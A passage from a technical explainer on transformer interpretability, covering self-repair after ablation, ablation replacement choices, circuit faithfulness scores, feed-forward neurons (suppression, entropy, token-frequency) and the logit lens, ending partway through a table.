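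Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation, but this figure is rough. They calculated the repair as a percentage of each head's direct effect, limited each value to between 0 and 100, and averaged over the tokens where the head mattered most. Their paper sometimes describes the result as a share of the direct effect and sometimes as a share of the repair, which are different quantities. They treat it as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

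### Erasure

Part of the remaining repair comes from erasure, in which a later component writes the negative of something an earlier one wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of this repair to a few neurons at a time. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet on over 40% of the tokens tested, a single final-layer neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of final-layer neurons also shifted slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out, so the sparse erasure neurons don't account for all of the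 repair.

Attention heads can erase as well, and a case in gelu-4l, a small transformer with four layers, shows how this can mislead direct logit attribution. A head in the first layer writes an output $b$. The proportion of it still present in the residual stream $x$ is

$$\frac{x \cdot b}{b \cdot b}$$

Across 300 texts, this ratio rose from about 0 to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through the second layer, and fell back to about 0 after the third layer's attention. Six heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, with a combined ratio of about −0.9. To check whether they were responding to the first head, researchers subtracted its output from the vectors that the third layer's heads copy and changed nothing else, and most of the erasure disappeared.

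The researchers then constructed prompts on which the first head would seem important:

1. They picked tokens that the head's usual output happens to favour, including "State", "bottom" and "Church".
2. For each token, they wrote a prompt that the model completes with it. "I went to university at Michigan" leads to "State", 1.89 logits ahead of "University". "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" leads to "bottom", 1.07 logits ahead of "top".
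3. They computed the head's direct share, which was substantial, as if the head had helped to choose "State".
4. They replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length and computed the share again. It hardly changed.

A head that favours "State" just as strongly without seeing "Michigan" does not explain why the model chose "State" here. The same replacement drastically changed the shares of four other heads that had scored highly on these prompts.

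The full sum of shares is still correct, because the erasing heads have negative shares that mostly cancel the first head's positive share. Over about 30,000 token positions, the first head's share and the share of what the erasing heads had copied from it had a correlation of −0.72. The mistake is to read the first head's share without the negative shares that offset it. The researchers deliberately chose misleading prompts in a very small model, so the case shows that this mistake can happen, but not how often.

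### Does anything switch on when a component fails?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent backups in self-repair are already active on an ordinary run, where they counteract the component in question. On this account, ablation releases the backups, whereas the term "self-repair" suggests that damage activates them. Ahmad and colleagues tested this claim on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

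Instead of deleting the signal in these core neurons, the team varied it in steps and measured the contribution $E$ of other single neurons and directions:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neuron has its normal value, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value that belongs to the opposite verdict. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, since its support for the verdict grows as the core signal weakens. The responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at values in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65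 to 0.91 depending on the model.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the repair the team checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that reversing a signal, unlike deleting it, does not necessarily shorten the final vector. The high proportion of counterweights may not be typical either, because the team selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

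Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, account for every part of the repair on a different task: completing a sentence with whichever of two names it hasn't repeated, as in the tests of RelP. Retrieval heads copy the right name, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of the name that the model is about to predict. After ablating retrieval heads, the team split the loss at the output, $H$, as follows:

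$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, $R$ is the drop in suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression clearly contributed, but it supplied only 0.32 logits, about a third of the repair. The other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51, and their net change doesn't show whether they had been suppressing the prediction or were newly active.

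The same method shows how repair varies with model size in the Pythia family. For the results in the last column, the team held the main compensating heads and the suppression heads at their original outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with repair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
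| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models favoured the right name slightly more after the damage than before, while Pythia-12B lost about two thirds of the removed contribution. Smaller models had more suppression to release, about 25% of the logit difference at 410M compared with 5% at 12B. Larger models still have protective responses, since blocking them raised the 12B model's loss from 0.58 to 1.02.

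If this trend continued, direct and total effects would agree better in larger models. It's too early to count on that, because Pythia dates from 2023, the largest model in either 2026 paper has 12 billion parameters, and neither paper tested a model released after 2024.

### Repair inside a single attention head

Softmax can hide the importance of an attention score before any later layer is involved. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove either the first or the second score alone, softmax moves its weight to the other of those two positions, and the output is still 1. If we remove both, all the weight moves to the third position and the output drops to 0.

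Gradients miss the effect for the same reason. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the amount by which the logit would grow per unit of that weight, the gradient with respect to the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between one position's contribution and the weighted average contribution of all positions. This difference is close to zero when every heavily weighted position makes the same contribution, even if the head's total contribution is large.

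*GIM*, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the prediction unchanged but computes this gradient with a softened softmax, dividing the scores by a temperature that Edin and colleagues set to 2. For scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same three values, the weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives the first score a gradient of 0.0045. Halving the scores raises the third weight to 0.063 and the formula's result to 0.030. The third position differs from the other two, so giving it more weight stops the terms from cancelling.

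The method also freezes the normalisation scale and halves gradients at products, much as RelP does. In tests on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it picked out influential input words better than the other gradient methods for most combinations of model and dataset. Edin and colleagues caution that the temperature changes gradients in several ways, so they can't attribute the improvement to self-repair specifically. The softened softmax sometimes made the explanations worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

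### Zero, mean or another prompt's output

Every ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice can reorder the components. Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" on every prompt, while component B adds 2 on prompts about France and subtracts 2 on prompts about Italy. The dataset contains equal numbers of both. On a prompt about France, and without any self-repair, the effects are:

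| Replacement | Effect of A | Effect of B | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 | A |
| Mean over the dataset | 0 | 2 | B |
| Output on a random prompt | 0 | 0 or 4, averaging 2 | B |

Zero ablation counts a constant preference for "Paris" as part of A's effect. Mean ablation and resampling measure only the part that depends on the prompt, which is usually what someone asking "why Paris here?" wants to know. However, mean ablation may replace A's output with a vector that no real prompt produces, because it averages many outputs. Resampling avoids this for the ablated component, but each result depends on which prompt supplied the replacement.

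Zero ablation also tends to disturb normalisation more than mean ablation or resampling does. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation reduced the normalisation scale on every token they examined, while mean ablation reduced it on 98.75% of tokens and resampling on 90.66%. For another head, in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been raising it. Some heads in GPT-2 small responded similarly to all three methods. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation scale.

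Ahmad and colleagues place all three replacements on their $\lambda$ scale. For a true statement on which a core neuron has activation $a$, and its false counterpart with activation $a'$, replacing the activation with $v$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

If the activations are 3 and 1, replacing the first with their average of 2 gives $\lambda = 0$, which removes the distinction between true and false as intended. Replacing it with zero gives $\lambda = -2$, a stronger push towards "false" than the false statement produces. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, replacing the first with zero gives $\lambda = -20$, so setting the same neuron to zero is a very different intervention on each pair.

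### Why separate effects don't add up

Direct shares add up to the logit difference, but total effects generally don't. In the example of the compensating layer, ablating the first component lowers the logit difference by 0.8 and ablating the later layer lowers it by 0.5, but ablating both lowers it by 2.5, because the later layer's contribution can no longer rise to 1.7.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum | Loss without both |
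|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions of 3 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A contributes 2, and B compensates | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Either one activates a neuron that adds 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A gate of 2 multiplies an input of 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The sum of the separate effects is smaller than the joint effect when components are redundant, and larger when their outputs are multiplied. In the third row, neither component has any total effect, so ablating one component at a time would miss both. Their direct effects are also zero because they act only through the later neuron. In the second row, A has a direct effect of 2, so comparing direct and total effects distinguishes compensation from plain redundancy. Edin and colleagues looked for such interactions in Llama 3.2 1B by removing a head's two largest attention scores, separately and then together. The joint effect was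 consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

Edin and colleagues argue that a redundant component should get credit for the prediction if it was active on the original run. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, yet both soldiers are responsible. On this view, a backup that becomes active only after an ablation gets no credit. The rule suits questions about how the model reached its answer. But the backup matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do after an edit, and only the total effect includes the backup's contribution.

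### Testing a whole circuit

Redundancy is a good reason to ablate components in groups. Arora and colleagues evaluate a circuit $C$ with two scores. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit works normally and every component outside it is set to its mean activation. $M$ is the full model, $M \setminus C$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component set to its mean activation.

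$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is easy to misread, because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated model has 0, and either of two heads is enough to produce the 4. A circuit with just one of these heads has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst result here, because the other head still produces the 4 after we remove the circuit. Adding the second head to the circuit lowers completeness to 0.

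Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the components outside a circuit mostly push against the answer, ablating them can raise faithfulness above 1. Both scores also depend on the replacement value. With mean ablation, a component that makes the same contribution on every prompt, like component A above, can be left out of the circuit without changing either score.

### Using direct attribution as a first measurement

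Direct logit attribution needs only one run of the model, rather than one per component, and a rough ranking is often enough to decide which components to examine. Rushing and Nanda make a similar point about ablation scores: a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a sizeable error rarely changes which ones stand out. They expect mistakes mainly among borderline components and on narrow tasks where repair is complete.

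Gupta and colleagues, for example, used both measurements. They identified retrieval heads by their attention patterns, ranked them by direct share, ablated the highest-ranked ones, and then recomputed the direct shares of all the other components to find the source of the repair. In Pythia-410M, the original shares predicted a loss of 0.8 logits that never reached the output, so the ablation alone would have suggested that the heads hardly mattered.

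A ranking by direct share still misses components that affect the prediction mainly through other components. Ahmad and colleagues note that direct attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, and they think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. The follow-up ablations therefore need to include some early components with small direct shares. Gradient-based scores such as RelP can help choose these components because the scores also count influence that passes through later layers.

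## What do feed-forward layers add to the prediction?

Shares and ablations measure how much a feed-forward layer matters to a prediction, but not what it adds. Two papers led by Mor Geva gave the first detailed account of this, covering the text that activates each neuron and the tokens its value vector favours. Later researchers kept much of this account but found neurons that don't fit it. Some of these lower the scores of likely tokens, and others change how confident the model is while favouring hardly any token.

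### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* tested the key-value comparison on WikiLM, the sixteen-layer Wikipedia model, which has 4,096 neurons per layer. If the comparison holds, each key should detect a recognisable pattern, and its value vector should favour the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

To test the keys, they picked ten neurons per layer at random and ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in its training text. For each neuron they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation, and a graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that at least three of them shared. Every neuron had at least one pattern, with 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military text ending in "base" or "bases",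 and one in the last layer to text about television shows. Up to layer nine most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word, while topics dominated from layer ten on. Deleting the last word changed the activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

These examples are the strongest matches from a very large collection. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, so when a neuron is active, the text usually matches its key much less well than the annotated examples do. Only one person annotated each neuron, and the team did not annotate random directions for comparison.

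To test the value vectors, the team multiplied each one by the output embedding and compared the highest-scoring token with the token that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement began to rise at layer 11 and peaked at 3.5%. A random guess from WikiLM's vocabulary of about 268,000 words would match 0.0004% of the time, so the upper value vectors contain information about the next word. But even at the peak, more than 96% of their top tokens did not match.

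Agreement was higher for value vectors that very strongly promoted one word. For 46 of the 100 strongest, that word was the next word in at least one of the neuron's top 50 examples. One vector promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of its examples, including a sentence that breaks off at "owing in large". Another promoted "jail", which was the next word in 4% of its examples.

Agreement may be near zero in lower layers because their value vectors don't represent next-word preferences. The vectors may instead use different coordinates from the final layer, in which case applying the output embedding to them gives misleading results. The memory paper suggests the second explanation but does not settle the question.

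Even in the upper layers, a single neuron usually does not determine which token its layer scores highest. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its value vectors. This can happen because the layer adds the scores from its sub-updates, so a token can have the highest total without ranking first in any of them. For example, if one sub-update gives three tokens scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3, the second token has the highest total, 4.

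### How a sub-update rescales probabilities

Geva and colleagues worked out what one sub-update does to the whole distribution. Suppose we apply the unembedding to the residual stream $x$ just before a feed-forward layer, so that each token $w$ has a provisional logit $x \cdot d_w$ and a provisional probability $p(w)$. Adding the sub-update $n_u v_u$ raises the logit by $n_u\,(v_u \cdot d_w)$. Softmax takes exponentials, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so

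$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)\, e^{\,n_u (v_u \cdot d_w)}}{\sum_{w'} p(w')\, e^{\,n_u (v_u \cdot d_{w'})}}$$

The sub-update multiplies each token's probability by a factor specific to that token, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to one. Each value vector therefore ranks the vocabulary in a fixed order. The activation determines how strongly this ranking affects the probabilities, and a negative activation reverses the order.

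A sub-update increases a token's probability only if the token's factor exceeds the probability-weighted average of all the factors. A positive score doesn't guarantee this, although Geva and colleagues state that a positive score increases the token's probability. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 50% and a sub-update adds 1 to the first token's logit and 2 to the second's, the first token's probability falls to 27% despite its positive score.

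The formula also leaves out normalisation. To test whether this matters for GPT-2, the team normalised each value vector before multiplying it by the output embedding. The new top 30 tokens overlapped with the original 30 by 64.5% on average, so the themes of the lists mostly stay the same. However, the test does not cover the normalisation scale, and a neuron can change every logit at once by changing that scale.

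### Do the top tokens share a concept?

Annotators examined the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of ten random value vectors per layer and noted any theme shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "burgers", and another's included "which", "whose" and "whom". The table gives the proportion of top tokens that annotators could tie to a concept.

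| What the annotators examined | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs, counting function words and punctuation as a concept | 46% | 39.4% |

The random vectors give a baseline for how often people find a theme in a list that has none. Subtracting their 16% from GPT-2's 36.7% leaves a real but moderate difference of about 21 percentage points. The contrast is sharper when only themes of meaning are counted, not grammar. These themes covered 24.9% of the tokens from GPT-2's value vectors and 4% of those from random vectors.

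It makes sense to split a layer into sub-updates because, apart from function words and punctuation, the top tokens of whole-layer outputs were less coherent than those of random vectors. But later layers receive the whole output, so listing the concepts in its parts does not yet explain what the layer contributed.

About 63% of GPT-2's top tokens matched no concept. Geva and colleagues believe that the annotators missed many concepts. The lists contain rare words and word fragments without any context, recognizing a theme such as "villages in Europe near rivers" requires outside knowledge, and annotating one vector took 8.5 minutes on average. These difficulties probably account for some of the 63%, but we can't tell how much from the experiment.

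### Promotion and elimination

Sub-updates can make a token the top prediction by raising its score or by lowering the scores of other tokens. To find out which they do, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 examples through WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2. They measured the size of each sub-update as $|n_u|\,\lVert v_u \rVert$ and kept the ten largest in each layer. They then examined two kinds of event. In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays until the last layer. In an elimination event, a feed-forward layer moves the leading token out of first place.

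For each event they recorded the highest, mean and lowest score that the ten sub-updates gave the token in question. The averages for GPT-2 were:

| Event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token takes first place (saturation) | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Token loses first place (elimination) | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Ten random sub-updates gave scores between −0.2 and 0.2. Tokens that became the top prediction had received a strong upward push from at least one sub-update. For tokens that lost the top position, the upward and downward pushes nearly cancelled out, so other tokens must have overtaken them. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

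The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The winning tokens also received a stronger downward push, −4.9 compared with −3.6. In WikiLM the highest scores followed the same pattern, at 1.2 and 0.5, but the means were close to zero for both kinds of event. The ten largest sub-updates typically make up only about 5% of the summed size of all sub-updates in a layer, so the test gives little evidence about the combined effect of thousands of small ones.

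The pattern also did not hold in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, where some of the largest sub-updates strongly lowered the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small groups of similar value vectors, which together make up 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors. Some groups promote common words and occur at all depths, while others promote rare tokens and occur in the upper layers. They are active mostly on very short inputs or when the next token is easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

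The memory paper had found an earlier hint of this. When a feed-forward layer changed the top-ranked token, the new one was rarely the token that the layer's own output ranked highest. It was usually a third token, as if the layer had suppressed the old top token and another had moved up.

### Changing the activations

If layers promote concepts, raising the right activations should change what the model writes. Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2's token lists for words such as "safe" and "thank", picked ten value vectors by hand in under five minutes, and fixed their activations at 3. They ran 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. The proportion of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 47%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

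For comparison, the same treatment of ten value vectors whose token lists an automatic grader had rated as non-toxic reduced toxicity by only 10%, so most of the effect came from the theme of the hand-picked vectors rather than from disturbing ten neurons. A filter that blocked banned words reduced toxicity by 20%. Another method, which lowers the probability of words that a deliberately toxic version of the prompt would make more likely, reduced it by 37% with a smaller rise in perplexity.

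Fixing an activation at 3 adds the same vector at every token, whatever the text is about. The experiment therefore shows that these value vectors can affect the output in the way their token lists suggest, but not that the ten neurons normally keep GPT-2's language clean.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, tried the reverse, removing toxic value vectors from GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B, a small recent model with gated feed-forward layers. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic text, then set to zero the activations of the 500 value vectors most closely aligned with the classifier's direction. This lowered the average toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

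Duan and colleagues attribute this small effect to value vectors that do not look toxic individually but add up to a toxic vector. Suppose the first of two coordinates stands for toxicity. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) both point mostly elsewhere, so a search for toxic vectors would miss them, but their sum (2, 0) is purely toxic. The effect would also be small if later layers compensated for the removed vectors, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Duan and colleagues then removed a set of toxic directions from the feed-forward weights of every layer, instead of removing individual neurons. Across six models, this reduced toxicity more than the methods they compared it with.

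Their results also confirm that the sign of the activation matters. One value vector in Qwen3 has "stable" and "heed" among its top tokens, but it promotes swear words when its activation is negative. A list of the highest-scoring tokens therefore leaves out what such a neuron promotes at negative activations.

Geva and colleagues also used sub-updates to stop the computation early. They grouped WikiLM's value vectors into clusters and recorded which clusters supplied the largest sub-updates at the layer where the prediction became final. When a new input activated a similar set of clusters, the model stopped at that layer. Its prediction matched the full model's 94.1% of the time, and the rule skipped 20% of the layers. A simple classifier that used only the residual stream reached 94.4% accuracy and skipped 18.8%, so knowing the sub-updates brought little practical advantage.

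### Neurons that delete the current token

Geva's two papers mostly examined the top of each value vector's ranking, while *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) also examined the bottom. It studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and found many neurons in the first half of the network that detect individual tokens. A neuron counted as a detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens was present, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons.

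In over 80% of these neurons, the value vector points away from the tokens that activate the neuron. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model detects "weather" and its variants. It promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and lowers the score of "weather" itself.

Lowering the current token's score makes sense because the residual stream starts as that token's embedding. In a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, such as GPT-2, the embedding of "weather" favours "weather" as the next word, although words seldom repeat immediately. Earlier researchers had assumed that later additions to the stream outweigh the current token. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes it, but their evidence is the direction of the weights, not ablation of the neurons.

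They also found neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the words are. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons together cover every possible position. Their keys don't match any textual pattern, so the memory account doesn't cover them. Many other neurons in the first half of the network may contribute nothing. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on a varied sample of over 20 million tokens.

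### Suppression neurons near the output

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for specialised neurons automatically. They multiplied each value vector by the unembedding and measured the kurtosis and skew of the resulting token scores. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to zero, and skew shows whether the extreme scores are positive or negative. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew, so they raise a small set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, so they lower a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower another, such as tokens with a leading space and tokens without one.

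Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues found this order in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights, and largely the same order in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They revise the promotion claim to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress tokens.

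Suppression neurons lower the logits of a set of tokens, but they are far more active when the next token does belong to that set, so they do not mainly block wrong answers. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, tends to be active just before a year such as "1970". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many neurons contribute evidence for and against a class of tokens, and that together they produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could. If prediction neurons add 5 to the logit of a year and a suppression neuron subtracts 2, the year may still be the top prediction, but with a lower probability. Direct logit attribution correctly gives the suppression neuron a negative share here, but this does not imply that the neuron malfunctioned or was promoting another token.

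These suppression neurons help explain why McGrath and colleagues saw late feed-forward layers lowering the score of the most likely token. They resemble the erasure neurons involved in self-repair, but they are defined by their output weights, whereas erasure neurons are defined by how they respond to another component.

### Confidence through the normalisation scale

Gurnee and colleagues found that raising the activation of one neuron in the final layer of GPT-2 Medium spread the model's probability over more tokens. They called it an entropy neuron because entropy measures this spread. The neuron had puzzled them because its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its value vector had almost no effect on the relative scores of tokens. Training penalises large weights, so they are unlikely to persist unless they are useful.

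Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores.
2. This addition barely changes any logit directly, but it makes the final vector longer.
3. Normalisation divides the longer vector by a larger number.
4. All the differences between logits shrink by the same factor, which brings the probabilities closer together without changing the order of the tokens.

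We can show this in the invented model with "Paris" and "Rome" by adding a third coordinate that the unembedding multiplies by zero. The final vector is now (3, 1, 0), and root-mean-square normalisation divides it by $\sqrt{(9+1+0)/3} \approx 1.83$. The logit difference is $2/1.83 \approx 1.10$, so "Paris" has a probability of 75%. If an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 5), the divisor becomes $\sqrt{(9+1+25)/3} \approx 3.42$ and the difference falls to about 0.59. "Paris" is still more likely than "Rome", but its probability falls to 64%.

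Direct logit attribution assigns the neuron a share of exactly zero for both cities. Freezing the normalisation scale makes attribution more reliable for most components, but it hides this neuron's entire effect.

The mechanism can work in a real model only if the unembedding has some input directions that barely affect the logits. GPT-2 small's unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so every direction could affect them. But when Stolfo and colleagues calculated how strongly it stretches each direction, the values dropped sharply around the 755th, leaving about a dozen directions with almost no influence on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

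The team then replaced neurons' activations with their averages on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, freezing the scale did not significantly affect how much the replacement changed the model's loss, which is its penalty for giving the right token a low probability. For six entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it.

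Some feed-forward neurons make the model less certain. The strongest example in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice, for example, the model copies it the second time and becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first occurrence, and the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

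The neuron's activation depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Disabling three of these heads reduced the activation close to its level before the repetition. The heads that make the model confident therefore also help activate a neuron that limits that confidence.

The account is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues saw cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and Stolfo and colleagues report that the effects vary between models.

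Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which affect confidence by changing the logits directly. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the training data. When a model is uncertain, its predictions move closer to these overall frequencies. Pythia-410M on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so one of its neurons brings the predictions closer by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Some of the vectors that Geva and colleagues found promoting rare tokens in the upper layers of GPT-2 may do something similar, although nobody has matched the two groups neuron by neuron.

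### Do these findings hold for gated layers?

Most of the evidence above comes from GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and WikiLM, whose feed-forward layers have no gate. Researchers still commonly describe these layers as key-value memories, and Zhang and colleagues do so in their 2026 survey. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* also applies this description to gated SwiGLU layers.

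According to *MemoryLLM* (2026), the gate makes it harder to describe what a key detects because it can strengthen or weaken each key's match with the input. Even without a gate, according to the paper, a key responds to vectors that attention has already mixed with context, so researchers have to search large amounts of text by hand to find out what activates it. *MemoryLLM* proposes a design whose inputs come from a fixed set based on the vocabulary, so people can list them in advance.

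The confidence mechanism does carry over to models with gated layers. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in two of them, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. Llama's RMSNorm still divides by a scale, which is all the mechanism requires.

There is also evidence that gated neurons remove information. Gerstner and Schütze examined twelve gated models and compared the direction each neuron detects (its input weights) with the direction it writes (its output weights). Enrichment neurons write more of what they detect, and depletion neurons reduce it. Enrichment dominates in the early-middle layers, and later layers tend more towards depletion. This resembles the shift from prediction to suppression that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, although they compared output weights with the vocabulary instead of with input weights.

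Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, returned to token lists with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They start from the view that most neurons mix several concepts, so that a single list blurs them together. Neurons that clearly represent one concept tend to have high kurtosis: in Llama-2-7B, the median neuron from an existing collection of such neurons had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in the same layers. The method, called ROTATE, therefore looks for vectors $v$ that lie close to a neuron's weight vector $w$ but have higher kurtosis when multiplied by the unembedding $U$. It minimises

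$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much kurtosis counts against closeness to $w$. After finding one vector, ROTATE hides the tokens that contributed most to it and searches again, up to 50 times per neuron. Each resulting vector is a "vocabulary channel".

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether channels from the gate vector describe what activates a neuron. Language models wrote a description of each channel, then produced texts that fitted it and texts that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts. In layer 18 of Llama, 71% of channels passed, compared with 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma, the figures were 46% and 17%. The descriptions drew on texts that activated the channel as well as on its tokens, so these scores do not measure how informative the tokens are by themselves.

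A simpler baseline repeatedly took the highest-scoring tokens from the original weight vector without rotating it. On Gemma, it did no better than chance at predicting what activates a gated neuron, although Geva and colleagues had found themes in many of GPT-2's value vectors by reading the highest-scoring tokens.

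## At what depth does the model settle on its completion?

Suppression neurons near the output can lower the score of a token that earlier layers raised, so the leading candidate halfway through the network may not be the model's final answer. Researchers usually track the candidates from layer to layer with the logit lens, which the pseudonymous nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*.

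### Reading a prediction layer by layer

To use the lens, a researcher records the residual stream after some layer, decodes it as if it were the final one, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $F_{\ell'}$ is what each remaining layer adds, the lens and the model's real output differ by one sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U, \qquad \text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}\Big) W_U$$

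The lens is therefore the same as a zero ablation of all the remaining layers at once. Before normalisation, it is also a running total of the shares from direct logit attribution. Here is the reading for the invented model with "Paris" and "Rome":

| Read after | Residual stream | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | 1.41 | 80% |
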